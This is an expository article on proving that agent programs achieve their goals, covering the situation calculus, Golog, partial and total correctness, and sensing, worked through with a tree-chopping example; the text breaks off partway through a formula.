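# Proving that an agent program achieves its goal, and how proof differs from testing

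## What it means for an agent program to achieve its goal

An agent program chooses actions in an environment, usually in response to what the agent senses there. A proof that the program achieves its goal shows, from stated assumptions about the environment, that the goal comes about in every case those assumptions allow. Testing, the more familiar way to gain confidence in a program, means running it in a number of cases and observing what happens. Researchers in automated planning, logic and software verification have spent decades working out what a proof about an acting program has to establish, and as late as 1996 they had no agreed answer. In *What Is Planning in the Presence of Sensing?*, Levesque (1996) pointed out that software already existed for generating conditional plans (plans that branch on what the agent senses), although nobody had clearly specified what that software was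 meant to find, or when a plan was correct.

Several later papers work through the same small example. Sardina, De Giacomo and colleagues, in *On the Limits of Planning over Belief States under Strict Uncertainty*, describe an agent that has to cut down a tree without knowing how many chops it will take. Belle (2018), in *On Plans With Loops and Noise*, treats that number as the tree's thickness, which comes to the same thing. The thickness is a whole number, at least 1 at the start. The action *chop* removes one unit, and a tree of thickness 0 is down. The action *look* leaves the tree as it is and shows the agent whether the tree still stands, though not how thick it is. The program is about as simple as a program with a loop can be:

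```
repeat
    chop
    look
until the tree is down
```

### Agents, environments and runs

An agent is something that acts on its surroundings. Wooldridge, Parsons and Payne (2013) contrast agents with expert systems such as MYCIN, an early medical diagnosis program that got its information from a user's answers to its questions and did not operate on patients.

*Logic for Multiagent Systems* (Leuştean, 2024) presents the usual formal model. The environment starts in some state. The agent picks an action, and the environment moves to one of the states that action could produce. The agent then picks its next action based on the history so far, and the cycle repeats. The agent does not know in advance which state will result, and the same action performed twice in apparently identical circumstances may have different effects.

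A run is one complete history of this exchange, with states and actions alternating. For a tree of thickness 2 the run is

2, *chop*, 1, *look*, 1, *chop*, 0, *look*, 0

and there the program stops. A program generally has many possible runs, because the starting state may be unknown or because the environment may respond in more than one way. In the tree example each action has exactly one result, so the initial thickness settles everything that follows. There is one run for each thickness, and therefore an infinite number of runs.

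A single run can also be infinite, and a definition that leaves out infinite runs can count a program as achieving a goal it never achieves. Leuştean's formal definition admits only finite, finished runs. Under that definition, a program that looks at the tree forever and never chops has no runs, so any claim about "every run" of it is true for lack of a counterexample, including the claim that every run fells the tree. *On the Computational Complexity of Designing Bounded Agents* (Laurence, Dunne and Wooldridge, 2003) avoids the problem by cutting each run off after a fixed number of actions (the number of states multiplied by the number of available actions) and requiring the goal to have occurred by then. This works when the environment has finitely many states. If there is no limit on the tree's thickness, no fixed cutoff is suitable, so the definition has to include infinite runs.

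### Every run, some run, most runs

An achievement goal is a condition that must become true at some point in the run. Let *G* be the set of states in which it holds. An agent program achieves the goal with certainty in a given environment when

for every run *r* of the program in that environment, some state in *r* belongs to *G*.

Leuştean calls this the pessimistic definition of success and gives two others. The optimistic definition requires only one successful run. Under the probabilistic definition, the degree of success is the probability that the run satisfies the goal.

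The three definitions can give different results even for a simple program. Take one that chops three times and does nothing else. It fells a tree of thickness 3, so it succeeds on the optimistic definition, but it leaves a tree of thickness 4 standing, so it fails on the pessimistic one. Calculating a probability of success requires a distribution over thicknesses. In one of Belle's examples, each thickness from 1 to 10 has probability 0.1, so three chops are enough with probability 0.3.

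"Most runs succeed" has no definite meaning without such a distribution. Sardina and colleagues work under what they call strict uncertainty, where the possibilities are known but their probabilities are not. If there is no largest thickness, we can't treat all thicknesses as equally likely either, because equal probabilities over infinitely many whole numbers cannot add up to 1. The claim that every run succeeds requires no probabilities, but it does require a definite set of possibilities, and any proof depends heavily on that set.

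A maintenance goal is a condition that must stay true throughout the run. Formally, it specifies a set *B* of bad states that no run may contain. Leuştean describes both kinds of goal as games against the environment. The agent wins an achievement game if it can force the environment into *G*, and a maintenance game if it can stay out of *B* forever. Real tasks tend to combine the two, as when the tree has to come down without ever landing on the shed. Either requirement alone is easy to satisfy in a useless way. The agent can keep the shed safe by never touching the axe, unless wind blows the tree down, or it can fell the tree without regard for where it lands.

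All of these definitions concern states of the environment, not the agent's beliefs about it. The difference matters for programs that have goals written into them, such as BDI agents, which are programmed in terms of beliefs (what the agent takes to be true), desires (its goals) and intentions (the plans it has adopted). A BDI version of the tree program might contain a rule that if the agent has the goal of felling the tree and believes the tree is standing, it adopts the plan of chopping and then looking. Once it believes the tree is down, it drops the goal. If the sensor is faulty and *look* returns "down" too early, the agent drops its goal while the tree is still standing. By the definition above, that run is a failure, even if the agent acted sensibly on its beliefs. Some researchers who verify BDI programs deliberately aim to prove a weaker claim, that the agent never chooses an option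 it believes to be bad, because nobody has an exact model of the real world against which to prove the stronger one.

### Why a list of chops fails and the loop succeeds

If the program is a fixed, finite list of actions containing *k* chops, it fails on a tree of thickness *k* + 1, because one unit remains when the list runs out. This holds for any *k*, so no finite list fells every tree. Belle gives the example of three chops and a tree four units thick in *Analyzing Generalized Planning Under Nondeterminism*. Laurence and colleagues call agents of this sort oblivious, meaning that they choose each action by how many actions they have already performed, without regard to the current state.

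An endless list of instructions, *chop, chop, chop* and so on, satisfies the letter of the definition, because on a tree of thickness *n* the run passes through the goal state after *n* chops. But the program has no instruction to stop, so its next instruction is to chop a tree that is already down, which the example's axioms make impossible. For this reason, many definitions of a correct plan require more than passing through *G*. Sardina and colleagues require that the plan stop, and that the agent believe the goal holds when it does. Belle separates goal satisfaction from termination, so that one can ask about each on its own.

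The loop meets the stronger standard. The proof uses induction to show that, on a standing tree of thickness *n*, the program performs exactly *n* chops and then stops with the tree down. The first step is to show that this holds for *n* = 1, and the second is to show that if it holds for any positive whole number *n*, it also holds for *n* + 1.

- For *n* = 1, the first chop brings the thickness to 0, *look* shows that the tree is down, and the program stops.
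- Suppose the claim holds for thickness *n*, and consider a tree of thickness *n* + 1. The first chop leaves *n* units. Since *n* is at least 1, *look* shows that the tree is standing and the program goes back to the top of its loop, facing a standing tree of thickness *n*. By supposition it now performs *n* more chops and stops with the tree down. That makes *n* + 1 chops in all.

Each run therefore consists of *n* chops and *n* looks, or 2*n* actions. Every run is finite, but no single number limits the length of all of them, because a thick enough tree will take more actions than any proposed limit. Sardina and colleagues showed that one natural definition of a correct plan, stated only in terms of the agent's changing beliefs, accepts only plans with such a limit and so rejects the tree-chopping loop.

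### Axioms, entailment and proof

The induction above relied on facts about chopping and looking. A fully explicit version states those facts as axioms, which are sentences assumed without proof. A domain theory is a set of axioms stating what is initially true, when each action is possible, and what each action changes. In the domain theory for the tree, the initial thickness is a whole number of at least 1, a chop is possible only on a standing tree and lowers the thickness by 1, and a look does not change the thickness.

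An interpretation assigns meanings to the symbols in the axioms. It specifies which objects exist, what "thickness" measures and what its value is at the start. An axiom may be true in one interpretation and false in another. A set of axioms entails a conclusion if the conclusion is true in every interpretation in which all the axioms are true. Logicians write this as *axioms* ⊨ *conclusion*. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces this account of logical consequence to Alfred Tarski's work of 1936.

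The word "every" in that definition lets a single argument cover infinitely many trees. The axioms leave the initial thickness open, so they are true in an interpretation where it is 2 and in another where it is 7,000, and whatever they entail holds in both. The axioms can also be true of things other than trees. Belle notes that the same loop clears a table holding an unknown number of objects, if the agent picks one up, puts it away and checks whether any are left. If "thickness" means the number of objects and "chop" means putting one away, all the axioms are true, so the conclusion is too. The result is general because it doesn't depend on what the words ordinarily mean, but for the same reason someone has to check separately that the axioms fit the actual tree.

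Levesque's 1996 specification defines a correct plan as a program that the robot would know, at the outset, to lead to a final situation in which the goal is satisfied. The domain theory and a description of the program must together entail that the program reaches such a situation from every initial state the robot considers possible.

A proof is a finite series of steps, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier steps by an accepted rule. A person or a computer can check these steps, whereas nobody can inspect infinitely many interpretations one at a time. Checking the proof is enough if the proof system is sound, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Classical Logic* defines as the property that no deduction leads from true premises to a false conclusion. The converse property, completeness, is that every valid argument has a deduction. Ordinary first-order logic, in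 which "all" and "some" range over individual objects, has both properties, but it cannot in general express "after some finite number of repetitions", which is needed to describe loops. Belle therefore uses second-order logic, which can also speak of all relations among objects. No mechanical proof system for full second-order logic is both sound and complete. A proof about a loop is still as trustworthy as any other, but there is no guarantee that every true claim of this kind has a proof within a given system.

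### Verifying, finding and testing

Verifying a program means taking it as given and showing that all its runs reach the goal. Finding a program is a different task, which Laurence and colleagues call the agent design problem. Only the environment and the goal are given, and one must determine whether any program would work and, if so, produce one that does. The search can take a great deal of computation even in small finite environments. One approach is to have one procedure propose candidates and another check them, so that only the checker has to be reliable. *Planning with Loops* (Levesque 2005) separates generating plans from verifying them in this way.

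Testing also takes a given program, but it examines only chosen runs. *Using Theorem Proving to Verify Properties of Agent Programs*, a chapter on proofs about BDI-style agents, says formal verification gives a degree of certainty that conventional testing can hardly provide, especially for autonomous systems in open environments. A tester might run the loop on trees of thickness 1 to 1,000 and see every tree fall. The program could still have a fault that first appears at 1,001, such as a counter that overflows. The induction covers 1,001 and every other thickness, but it is about the program and the tree as the axioms describe them, whereas a test with a real axe involves the real sensor and the real wood. How much a finite set of successes supports a claim about untested cases depends on how the tester chose the test cases and what else is known about the program.

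The proof depends heavily on the axiom that each chop removes a unit. Sardina and colleagues add one more possible starting state, in which the "tree" is really a steel lamp post and chopping has no effect, and prove that no plan is then guaranteed to succeed. The agent could not discover its mistake by looking, because a lamp post and a sufficiently thick tree would both still be standing after any number of chops. Dennis, a computer scientist at the University of Manchester who uses automated checking to verify agents' choices, treats such assumptions about the environment as something to monitor while the system runs. This helps only where the agent's sensors can reveal that an assumption has failed.

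A milder change is to let the axe miss. Belle considers a chop that does nothing with probability 0.1. An endless series of misses then has probability zero, but it is still a possible run, and the tree never falls in it. So the loop achieves its goal with probability 1, but no longer on every run. Belle's 2018 paper still counts the loop as correct and terminating, because from any point the loop can reach, some continuation fells the tree and stops. In *Analyzing Generalized Planning Under Nondeterminism*, Belle argues that Levesque's definition, when applied to actions like this one, requires only one correct execution, and that this is unlikely to be adequate.

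## Goal achievement as a consequence of a domain theory

The idea that a machine could decide what to do by proving that its actions will achieve its goal is nearly as old as artificial intelligence. In *Programs with Common Sense*, McCarthy (1960) proposed a program called the advice taker that would draw conclusions from sentences in a formal language. His example was a man at his desk at home who wants to get to the airport. The premises are that the desk and the car are at home, that the home is walkable and the county drivable, and that going somewhere puts the traveller there. The predicate *canachult*(x, y, z) means that wherever x holds, the action y is possible and ultimately brings about a situation where z holds. Another premise combines two such facts into one, so the program can conclude that walking to the car and then driving will get the man from his desk to the airport. From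 that conclusion and the goal, it derives an instruction to start walking.

This notation does not mark when a sentence is true. The premise that the man is at his desk has no date, although the plan will make it false. McCarthy and Hayes (1969), in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, dealt with this by giving every changeable fact a situation as an extra argument, in a language called the situation calculus. They called a changeable fact or quantity a fluent. The fluent *raining*(x, s) is true when it is raining at place x in situation s. The term *result*(p, σ, s) is the situation that results when person p carries out strategy σ starting from s, and it has no value if the strategy never terminates. To prove that a strategy achieves a goal, one proves from the axioms that the goal holds in the resulting situation. McCarthy and Hayes showed how to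 set up such a proof even for strategies with loops, such as walking 17 blocks south, turning right and walking on until the street sign reads "Chestnut Street".

Green (1969), in *Application of Theorem Proving to Problem Solving*, used his theorem prover QA3 to find plans. Its axioms described each action as a function from one state to another. In one example, an object starts at point *b* in state s₁, and a robot can push it from *b* to *c* and from *c* to *d*. Green had QA3 prove that there is a state in which the object is at *d*. The proof was constructive, meaning that it produced an expression for such a state, *push*(*object*, *c*, *d*, *push*(*object*, *b*, *c*, s₁)). Read from the inside out, this expression gives the plan of pushing the object from *b* to *c* and then from *c* to *d*.

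Two later contributions led to the version that researchers use today. Reiter (1991), in *The frame problem in the situation calculus*, gave a compact way to write axioms stating what actions change and what they leave unchanged. Levesque, Reiter and colleagues (1997), in *Golog*, built a programming language on such axioms, intended for robots, industrial processes and software agents. Golog has tests, loops and choices like other languages, but its elementary instructions are the actions the axioms describe.

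### The parts of a basic action theory

Reiter's kind of domain theory is called a basic action theory. De Giacomo, Lespérance and Levesque (2000) set out its parts in *ConGolog, a concurrent programming language based on the situation calculus*. In this later work a situation is a history of actions, whereas McCarthy and Hayes had taken it to be the complete state of the universe at an instant. The constant S₀ is the initial situation, in which nothing has happened yet, and *do*(a, s) is the situation after action a in situation s. So *do*(*look*, *do*(*chop*, S₀)) is the history in which the agent chops and then looks. Looking and then chopping is a different situation, even though it leaves the tree in the same state.

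We can write a basic action theory D for the tree as follows. Its axioms hold for all values of a, s and n. The sign ≡ means "if and only if", ∧ means "and", and ∨ means "or".

```
Initial axiom          thickness(S0) ≥ 1

Preconditions          Poss(chop, s) ≡ thickness(s) ≥ 1
                       Poss(look, s) ≡ true

Successor state axiom  thickness(do(a, s)) = n  ≡
                           (a = chop ∧ n = thickness(s) − 1)
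                         ∨ (a ≠ chop ∧ n = thickness(s))

Unique names           chop ≠ look

Definition of goal     Goal(s) ≡ thickness(s) = 0
```

*Poss*(a, s) means that action a is possible in situation s. Thickness is an integer, and the theory has to allow negative values because *do*(*chop*, s) exists as a history even if the tree is already down in s. The precondition for chopping keeps such histories out of every run. D also contains foundational axioms that are the same in every domain. They make different histories count as different situations, and they include an induction axiom under which every situation is reached from S₀ by a finite number of actions. The next section describes the further axioms needed for what the agent learns by looking.

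The successor state axiom covers both what changes the thickness and what does not. Logicians needed it because of a difficulty McCarthy and Hayes had while formalising a telephone call, in which a caller looks up a number in the phone book and then dials it. They could not prove that the call would go through until they added the premise that the caller still had a telephone after looking up the number, because their other axioms did not imply it. They observed that *n* actions and *m* fluents might require *mn* such premises. This is the frame problem, and the premises are called frame axioms. De Giacomo and colleagues put the number at around 2 × A × F for A actions and F fluents. For 100 of each, that is 20,000 axioms, nearly all of which state that something does not change.

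Lespérance, Levesque and Reiter, in *A Situation Calculus Approach to Modeling and Programming Agents*, derive Reiter's remedy step by step. For each fluent F, the modeller gathers all the conditions under which an action makes F true into one formula, γ⁺(a, s), and all the conditions under which an action makes F false into another, γ⁻(a, s). The modeller then assumes that these lists are complete, so that F never changes in any other way. It follows that

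F(*do*(a, s)) ≡ γ⁺(a, s) ∨ (F(s) ∧ ¬γ⁻(a, s))

where ¬ means "not". In words, F holds after an action if the action made it true, or if it held before and the action did not make it false. In an example from De Giacomo and colleagues, an object is broken after an action if the action was dropping it and it was fragile, or if a bomb exploded next to it, or if it was already broken and the action was not repairing it. Because the axiom is about all actions at once, painting the wall needs no axiom of its own, and the theory needs only one such axiom per fluent. The unique names axioms matter here because the reasoning depends on telling actions apart. To conclude that a broken vase stays broken while someone paints the wall, one has to know that painting is not repairing under another name.

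The subtitle of Reiter's paper describes the solution as simple "(sometimes)". The derivation above ignores indirect effects, where one change causes another through a standing constraint. McIlraith, in *Modeling and Programming Devices and Web Agents*, models a power plant in which water enters a header whenever the pump is on and both the pump and its power supply are working. Switching on the pump therefore changes two fluents. She compiles such constraints into the successor state axioms, which works if the chains of causes contain no cycles. She also states the completeness assumption explicitly, as an assumption that whoever wrote the axioms did the job properly. If the modeller has left out a cause, the theory will entail that nothing changed when something did. A later section discusses this problem.

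### Regression

Successor state axioms also provide a mechanical way to answer questions about later situations. Each of them equates a fact about *do*(a, s) with facts about s, so substituting the right-hand side for the left moves the question back by one action. Repeating the substitution eventually leaves a question about S₀ alone. This procedure is called regression. To find out whether the tree is down after the agent has chopped, looked and chopped again, we can write

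```
thickness(do(chop, do(look, do(chop, S0)))) = 0
thickness(do(look, do(chop, S0)))           = 1
thickness(do(chop, S0))                     = 1
thickness(S0)                               = 2
```

where the axioms make each line equivalent to the one above it. The preconditions regress in the same way. The first chop is possible if the initial thickness is at least 1, and the second if it is at least 2. This list of actions is therefore possible and fells the tree exactly when the initial thickness is 2. Since the initial axiom leaves the thickness open, D entails neither that the list works nor that it fails.

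Reiter proved that D entails a statement about a later situation exactly when the initial axioms and unique names axioms entail the regressed statement. A theorem prover can therefore set aside the axioms about change once it has finished substituting. But regression works backward from the last action, so the number of actions must be known. McIlraith therefore recommends it for programs without while-loops or procedures. The tree-chopping loop may perform any even number of actions, so it has no fixed last action from which to begin.

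### What it means for a Golog program to finish

To state claims about programs, and not only about lists of actions, Levesque and colleagues defined a formula *Do*(δ, s, s′). It means that program δ, started in situation s, can terminate in situation s′. The definition follows the structure of the program:

```
Do(a, s, s′)         =  Poss(a, s) ∧ s′ = do(a, s)

Do(φ?, s, s′)        =  φ[s] ∧ s′ = s

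Do(δ1 ; δ2, s, s′)   =  ∃s″ ( Do(δ1, s, s″) ∧ Do(δ2, s″, s′) )

Do(δ1 | δ2, s, s′)   =  Do(δ1, s, s′) ∨ Do(δ2, s, s′)

Do(πx.δ(x), s, s′)   =  ∃x Do(δ(x), s, s′)

Do(δ*, s, s′)        =  ∀P ( Closed(P, δ) → P(s, s′) )
```

Here ∃ means "there is", ∀ means "for all", and → means "if … then". A single action terminates if it is possible, and performing it adds it to the history. The test φ? succeeds if φ is true at that moment, and it changes nothing. The sequence δ₁ ; δ₂ needs an intermediate situation in which δ₁ can end and from which δ₂ can go on. The program δ₁ | δ₂ performs either δ₁ or δ₂, and πx.δ(x) picks some object x and performs δ(x).

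The last line defines δ*, which performs δ zero or more times. In the definition, P is a set of pairs of situations, and a pair (s, s′) represents that s′ can be reached from s by repeating δ. *Closed*(P, δ) means that P meets two conditions. It must contain every pair (s₁, s₁), since zero repetitions leave the situation unchanged, and whenever it contains (s₁, s₂) and one more δ leads from s₂ to s₃, it must contain (s₁, s₃). Many sets meet these conditions, including the set of all pairs, which would allow δ* to end anywhere. The definition therefore requires (s, s′) to be in every such set, and so in the smallest one, which contains only pairs where s′ can be reached from s by a finite number of repetitions.

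The more familiar constructs are abbreviations. "If φ then δ₁ else δ₂" stands for (φ? ; δ₁) | (¬φ? ; δ₂), and "while φ do δ" stands for (φ? ; δ)* ; ¬φ?. Recursive procedures have a longer definition, similar to that of δ*.

### Some run succeeds, or every finished run does

Two claims about a program δ look similar and differ a good deal in strength. The existence claim is

D ⊨ ∃s (*Do*(δ, S₀, s) ∧ *Goal*(s))

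and partial correctness is

D ⊨ ∀s (*Do*(δ, S₀, s) → *Goal*(s)).

The existence claim means that, for every initial state D allows, the program has at least one run that finishes with the goal achieved. Partial correctness means that every run that finishes ends with the goal achieved. For example, *chop*\* has a run with exactly *n* chops for a tree of any thickness *n*, so the existence claim is true. But it can also stop without chopping, leaving the tree standing, so it is not partially correct.

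The existence claim suits the way people first used Golog. As De Giacomo and Levesque explain in *An Incremental Interpreter for High-Level Programs with Sensing*, the original interpreter works offline, finding a complete successful sequence of actions before the agent performs any of them. Formally, it looks for a list of actions *a* such that D ⊨ *Do*(δ, S₀, *do*(*a*, S₀)). If the program offers a choice, the interpreter selects one that lets the program finish. In McIlraith's power plant, a shutdown procedure picks any component that is on and not vital, turns it off, and repeats. Suppose the boiler has to go off before the pump. The procedure doesn't specify this order, but the theorem prover finds that turning off the pump first is impossible and tries another choice.

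An agent that acts as it goes along cannot do this. In online execution, as De Giacomo and Levesque describe it, the agent makes each choice arbitrarily, acts on it at once and cannot undo it. Such an agent could choose the pump, pass the test that it is on and not vital, and then be stuck. For a program with choices, proving ∃s *Do*(δ, S₀, s) shows only that termination is possible. McIlraith's remark that this proof also shows that the program terminates is correct for programs without choices.

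Even offline, the existence claim can be true when no single list of actions is sure to work, because the right list may depend on facts that D leaves open. In an example Green gave in 1969, action *i* takes an automaton from *a* to either *b* or *c*, and reaching the goal *d* then requires action *j* from *b* or action *k* from *c*. The constructive proof gave the answer "*i* then *j*, or *i* then *k*", which is true but doesn't tell the automaton which action to take after *i*. Green fixed this by adding axioms for a conditional instruction, so that the answer could become "do *i*, and then *j* if at *b*, otherwise *k*".

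Partial correctness has the opposite weakness, because a program that never finishes satisfies it automatically. The same is true of any definition of success that counts only finished runs. The loop "while true do *look*" can end only by passing the test ¬*true*?, which always fails, so there is no s for which *Do*(δ, S₀, s) is true. A blocked program also has no finished runs. If the tree is standing at the start, the one-line program (*thickness* = 0)? waits for it to come down. Golog has no other processes or outside events that could fell the tree, so the program waits for ever and is partially correct for any goal.

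### Total correctness

Proving both claims together, that some run succeeds and that every finished run succeeds, is enough only for programs that never have more than one way to continue. Other programs may have one successful run alongside others that never finish. *Do* cannot distinguish these from programs that always finish, because it relates only the beginning and end of completed runs. We therefore need the finer description that De Giacomo and colleagues introduced to handle concurrency. *Trans*(δ, s, δ′, s′) means that one elementary step of program δ in situation s can lead to situation s′ with program δ′ still to be performed. *Final*(δ, s) means that δ may stop in s. A configuration is a pair of a remaining program and a situation, and a run is a series of steps from one configuration to the next.

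Total correctness then has three parts, each of which D must entail:

```
Goal on finishing   ∀s ( Do(δ, S0, s) → Goal(s) )

No blocked run      ∀δ′,s′ ( Trans*(δ, S0, δ′, s′) →
                             Final(δ′, s′) ∨ ∃δ″,s″ Trans(δ′, s′, δ″, s″) )

No infinite run     ∀P ( ∀δ1,s1 [ ∀δ2,s2 ( Trans(δ1, s1, δ2, s2) → P(δ2, s2) )
                                  → P(δ1, s1) ]
                         → P(δ, S0) )
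```

*Trans*\* means any finite number of steps, including none. The condition against blocked runs requires that the program can either stop or take another step at every point it can reach.

The condition against infinite runs requires the starting configuration to have every inherited property. A property is inherited if a configuration has it whenever all its immediate successors do. One such property is "no infinite run starts here", since an infinite run from a configuration must continue from one of its immediate successors. So if the condition holds, the program has no infinite run. Conversely, if the starting configuration lacks some inherited property, then one of its immediate successors lacks it too, as does one of that configuration's successors, and so on without end, which gives an infinite run.

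The following table applies these definitions to several programs for felling the tree, with D as above and the initial thickness open.

| Program | Some run succeeds | Partially correct | Totally correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| `chop ; chop ; chop` | no | no | no |
| `while true do look` | no | yes | no, it runs for ever |
| `(thickness = 0)?` | no | yes | no, it blocks at once |
| `chop*` | yes | no | no |
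| `chop* ; look ; (thickness = 0)?` | yes | yes | no, it may block |
| `look* ; chop* ; (thickness = 0)?` | yes | yes | no, it may look for ever |
| `while thickness > 0 do (chop ; look)` | yes | yes | yes |

The program `chop* ; look ; (thickness = 0)?` is easy to get wrong. It has a successful run for every tree, and the final test prevents it from finishing while the tree is standing. But an agent that chooses for itself when to stop chopping may stop too soon, look, and have only a failing test left to execute.

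McIlraith defines a safety property as one that must hold in every situation from S₀ to the end of a program's action sequence. Because the definition uses *Do*, it covers only executions that finish. A program that enters a dangerous state and then loops forever would satisfy it, so a maintenance goal is better stated as a condition on every configuration that *Trans*\* can reach.

### The proof for the tree

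Because D includes the axiom that the tree is standing at the start, the original repeat-until program performs the same actions as the while-loop in the last row of the table. Call that loop W. Written out in full, W is

((*thickness* > 0)? ; *chop* ; *look*)\* ; ¬(*thickness* > 0)?

The earlier induction on thickness still works, and an axiom now justifies each step. The claim is that, for every whole number *n* ≥ 0, if W starts in any situation s with *thickness*(s) = *n*, then every run of W is finite, does not block, and ends with the tree down.

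- Suppose *n* = 0. The test *thickness* > 0 fails, so the program cannot begin another pass. The exit test succeeds, so the program takes that step and finishes. The test has not altered the situation, and the thickness is still 0.
- Suppose the claim holds for *n*, and take a situation s with *thickness*(s) = *n* + 1. The exit test fails and the entry test succeeds, so the program can only begin a pass. Since *n* + 1 ≥ 1, the precondition axiom makes the chop possible, and by the successor state axiom *thickness*(*do*(*chop*, s)) = *n*. Looking is always possible. Since *look* ≠ *chop*, the other half of the successor state axiom applies, and the thickness after looking is still *n*. What remains of the program is W itself, in a situation of thickness *n*. By supposition every run from there is finite and unblocked and ends with the tree down. The program had no alternative at any of the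 three steps leading there, so the same is true of every run from s.

By induction the claim holds for every *n* ≥ 0. The initial axiom makes *thickness*(S₀) a whole number of at least 1, so the claim applies to S₀, and W is totally correct.

The initial axiom does not fix the tree's thickness, so the final step applies the claim to whatever number an interpretation assigns to *thickness*(S₀), and one entailment covers every tree. The final situation varies between interpretations, but each interpretation has one, and the tree is down in it. De Giacomo and colleagues list the open initial state as one way their language differs from ordinary theories of programs, which specify the initial state fully. Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024) also leave the initial state open in the blocks world they formalise in *A Syntactic Approach to Computing Complete and Sound Abstraction*. Their initial axioms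 place at least one block somewhere above a block C, without fixing how many.

A proof is more useful when its initial axioms assume less, because it covers more initial situations. If we replaced *thickness*(S₀) ≥ 1 with *thickness*(S₀) = 5, W would still be correct, but the proof would cover only a tree of thickness 5, and a fixed sequence of five chops would also be correct. If we instead weakened the axiom to *thickness*(S₀) ≥ 0, so that the tree might already be down, the proof for W would still work unchanged, since it started from *n* = 0. The "repeat" version of the program, which chops before it checks anything, would block on its first instruction if the tree was already down.

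Implementations often give up this generality. The Prolog implementation of Golog, as McIlraith notes, relies on a closed-world assumption, under which anything that does not follow from the stated facts counts as false. This amounts to assuming complete information about the initial state. Given a tree of thickness 5, the interpreter can work out what W does to that tree, but a tree of thickness 6 requires another run. Using the interpreter this way is closer to testing than to proof, although the axioms are the same.

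### Loops, whole numbers and second-order logic

The induction takes for granted that if you start at any whole number and keep subtracting 1, you arrive at 0 after finitely many steps. First-order axioms cannot guarantee this. To see why, take D with *Do* and *Trans* left aside, together with any collection of first-order axioms that are true of ordinary arithmetic, and add the infinite list

*thickness*(S₀) ≥ 2, *thickness*(S₀) ≥ 3, *thickness*(S₀) ≥ 4, …

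Any finite selection from this list is true of some ordinary tree. By the compactness theorem of first-order logic, if every finite part of a set of sentences has an interpretation that makes it true, so does the whole set. So there is an interpretation in which all the original axioms are true and the initial thickness is greater than every number one can reach by counting up from 0. Logicians call such values nonstandard. Subtracting 1 from a nonstandard number leaves another nonstandard number, so in this interpretation the agent chops forever. Since entailment requires truth in every interpretation, the first-order axioms do not entail that the loop terminates.

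The second-order induction axiom excludes these interpretations:

∀P [ (P(0) ∧ ∀n (P(n) → P(n + 1))) → ∀n ≥ 0 P(n) ]

P ranges here over every set of numbers, including the set of numbers reachable from 0 by counting. That set contains 0, and it contains n + 1 whenever it contains n, so by the axiom it contains every number, and there are no nonstandard ones. In first-order logic, there is only a separate induction axiom for each property that a formula of the language can express, and no formula expresses "reachable from 0 in finitely many steps". The definition of δ\* begins with ∀P for the same reason. As De Giacomo and colleagues point out, repeating a step any finite number of times is a transitive closure, and no first-order formula defines transitive closure in general.

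McCarthy and Hayes list the facts needed for their proof about reaching Chestnut Street, including that the street is a finite number of blocks away after the right turn. They comment that this fact has nothing to do with the ability to walk and might take a second-order sentence to express.

One can also get the same effect by considering only interpretations in which "whole number" has its standard meaning, as most mathematicians do without saying so. Another way is to add a transitive closure operator to first-order logic, as Fang and colleagues do for the more detailed of their two levels of description.

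McIlraith reports that first-order logic was adequate in practice for most of her purposes, and the tree example shows when this will be so. Suppose D also contained the axiom *thickness*(S₀) ≤ 10. Ten copies of "if *thickness* > 0 then (*chop* ; *look*)" in sequence would then do everything that W does. The program would have no loop, and regression could reduce the question to one about a number between 1 and 10.

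## Programs that depend on what the agent senses

The proof that the loop W fells every tree needed only two facts about *look*, that it is always possible and that it leaves the thickness alone. If we take *look* out of the program, leaving

while *thickness* > 0 do *chop*

the same induction shows that this shorter loop is totally correct as well. Yet an agent in a blindfold couldn't carry it out. What to do after each chop depends on whether the tree is still standing, and the agent has no way to tell. *Do* and *Trans* treat a test as passed if it is true, whether or not the agent can find that out.

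Baier and McIlraith, in *On planning with programs that sense*, illustrate the difficulty with a single instruction, "if φ then a else b", where both actions are always possible and the axioms don't determine whether φ is true. In every interpretation φ is either true or false, so one branch runs, and the axioms entail that the program finishes. But an agent that knows only the axioms cannot work out which action to perform. Adding an action that senses φ before the instruction solves this. To explain why, the theory has to describe what the agent knows as well as what is true.

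### Knowledge and sensing actions

The standard way to do this adds a fluent K, where K(s′, s) means that an agent in situation s might, for all it knows, be in s′. The agent knows φ if φ is true in every situation it considers possible:

Knows(φ, s) = ∀s′ ( K(s′, s) → φ[s′] )

Levesque and Lakemeyer (2007), in *Cognitive Robotics*, credit the logician Jaakko Hintikka with the idea of modelling knowledge this way, and Moore with treating the possibilities as objects that a formula can mention. An agent that is unsure of the tree's thickness considers several initial situations possible, S₀ and its alternatives. In the previous section, the different thicknesses belonged to different interpretations of the axioms. With K, they also appear together within one interpretation, so a formula can state that the agent does not know something. An agent needs to reason about what it does not know when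 deciding whether to look.

A further predicate describes what each action tells the agent. SF(a, s) is true if action a, performed in s, returns the reading 1, and false if it returns 0. For the tree we can write

```
SF(look, s)  ≡  thickness(s) = 0
SF(chop, s)  ≡  true
```

so *look* returns 1 if the tree is down, and the reading from *chop* is always the same and carries no information. Scherl and Levesque (1993), in *The Frame Problem and Knowledge-Producing Actions*, gave K a successor state axiom of its own:

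```
K(s″, do(a, s))  ≡  ∃s′ ( K(s′, s) ∧ s″ = do(a, s′)
                          ∧ [ SF(a, s′) ≡ SF(a, s) ] )
```

After doing action a, the agent considers a situation s″ possible if s″ results from doing a in some situation s′ that it previously considered possible, and a would have returned the same reading in s′ as it actually did. Chopping advances every possible situation by one step and rules none out. Looking rules out every situation that doesn't match the reading and changes nothing else.

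Suppose the tree has thickness 2 and the agent knows only that the thickness is 1, 2 or 3.

| Latest action | Reading | Actual thickness | Thicknesses the agent considers possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | | 2 | 1, 2, 3 |
| *chop* | | 1 | 0, 1, 2 |
| *look* | standing | 1 | 1, 2 |
| *chop* | | 0 | 0, 1 |
| *look* | down | 0 | 0 |

After each look, the tree is down in either all of the remaining situations or none of them, so the agent knows whether to continue. At the end, it also knows that the tree was initially 2 units thick, because the only remaining situation is a whole history that starts with a tree of that thickness. If the agent had known this at the start, it could have skipped both looks. After two chops, the thickness would have been 0 in every situation it considered possible, so it would have known that the tree was down.

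If the agent initially considers the actual situation possible, it still does after each action, because the axiom rules out only situations where the action would have returned a different reading. Everything the agent knows is then true. A later section covers agents with false beliefs.

### Levesque's specification of a plan

Levesque's 1996 requirement, that the robot know at the outset that the program leads to the goal, can now be written as a formula. Belle puts it in this form:

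```
D ∪ Σ ⊨ ∀s ( K(s, S0) →
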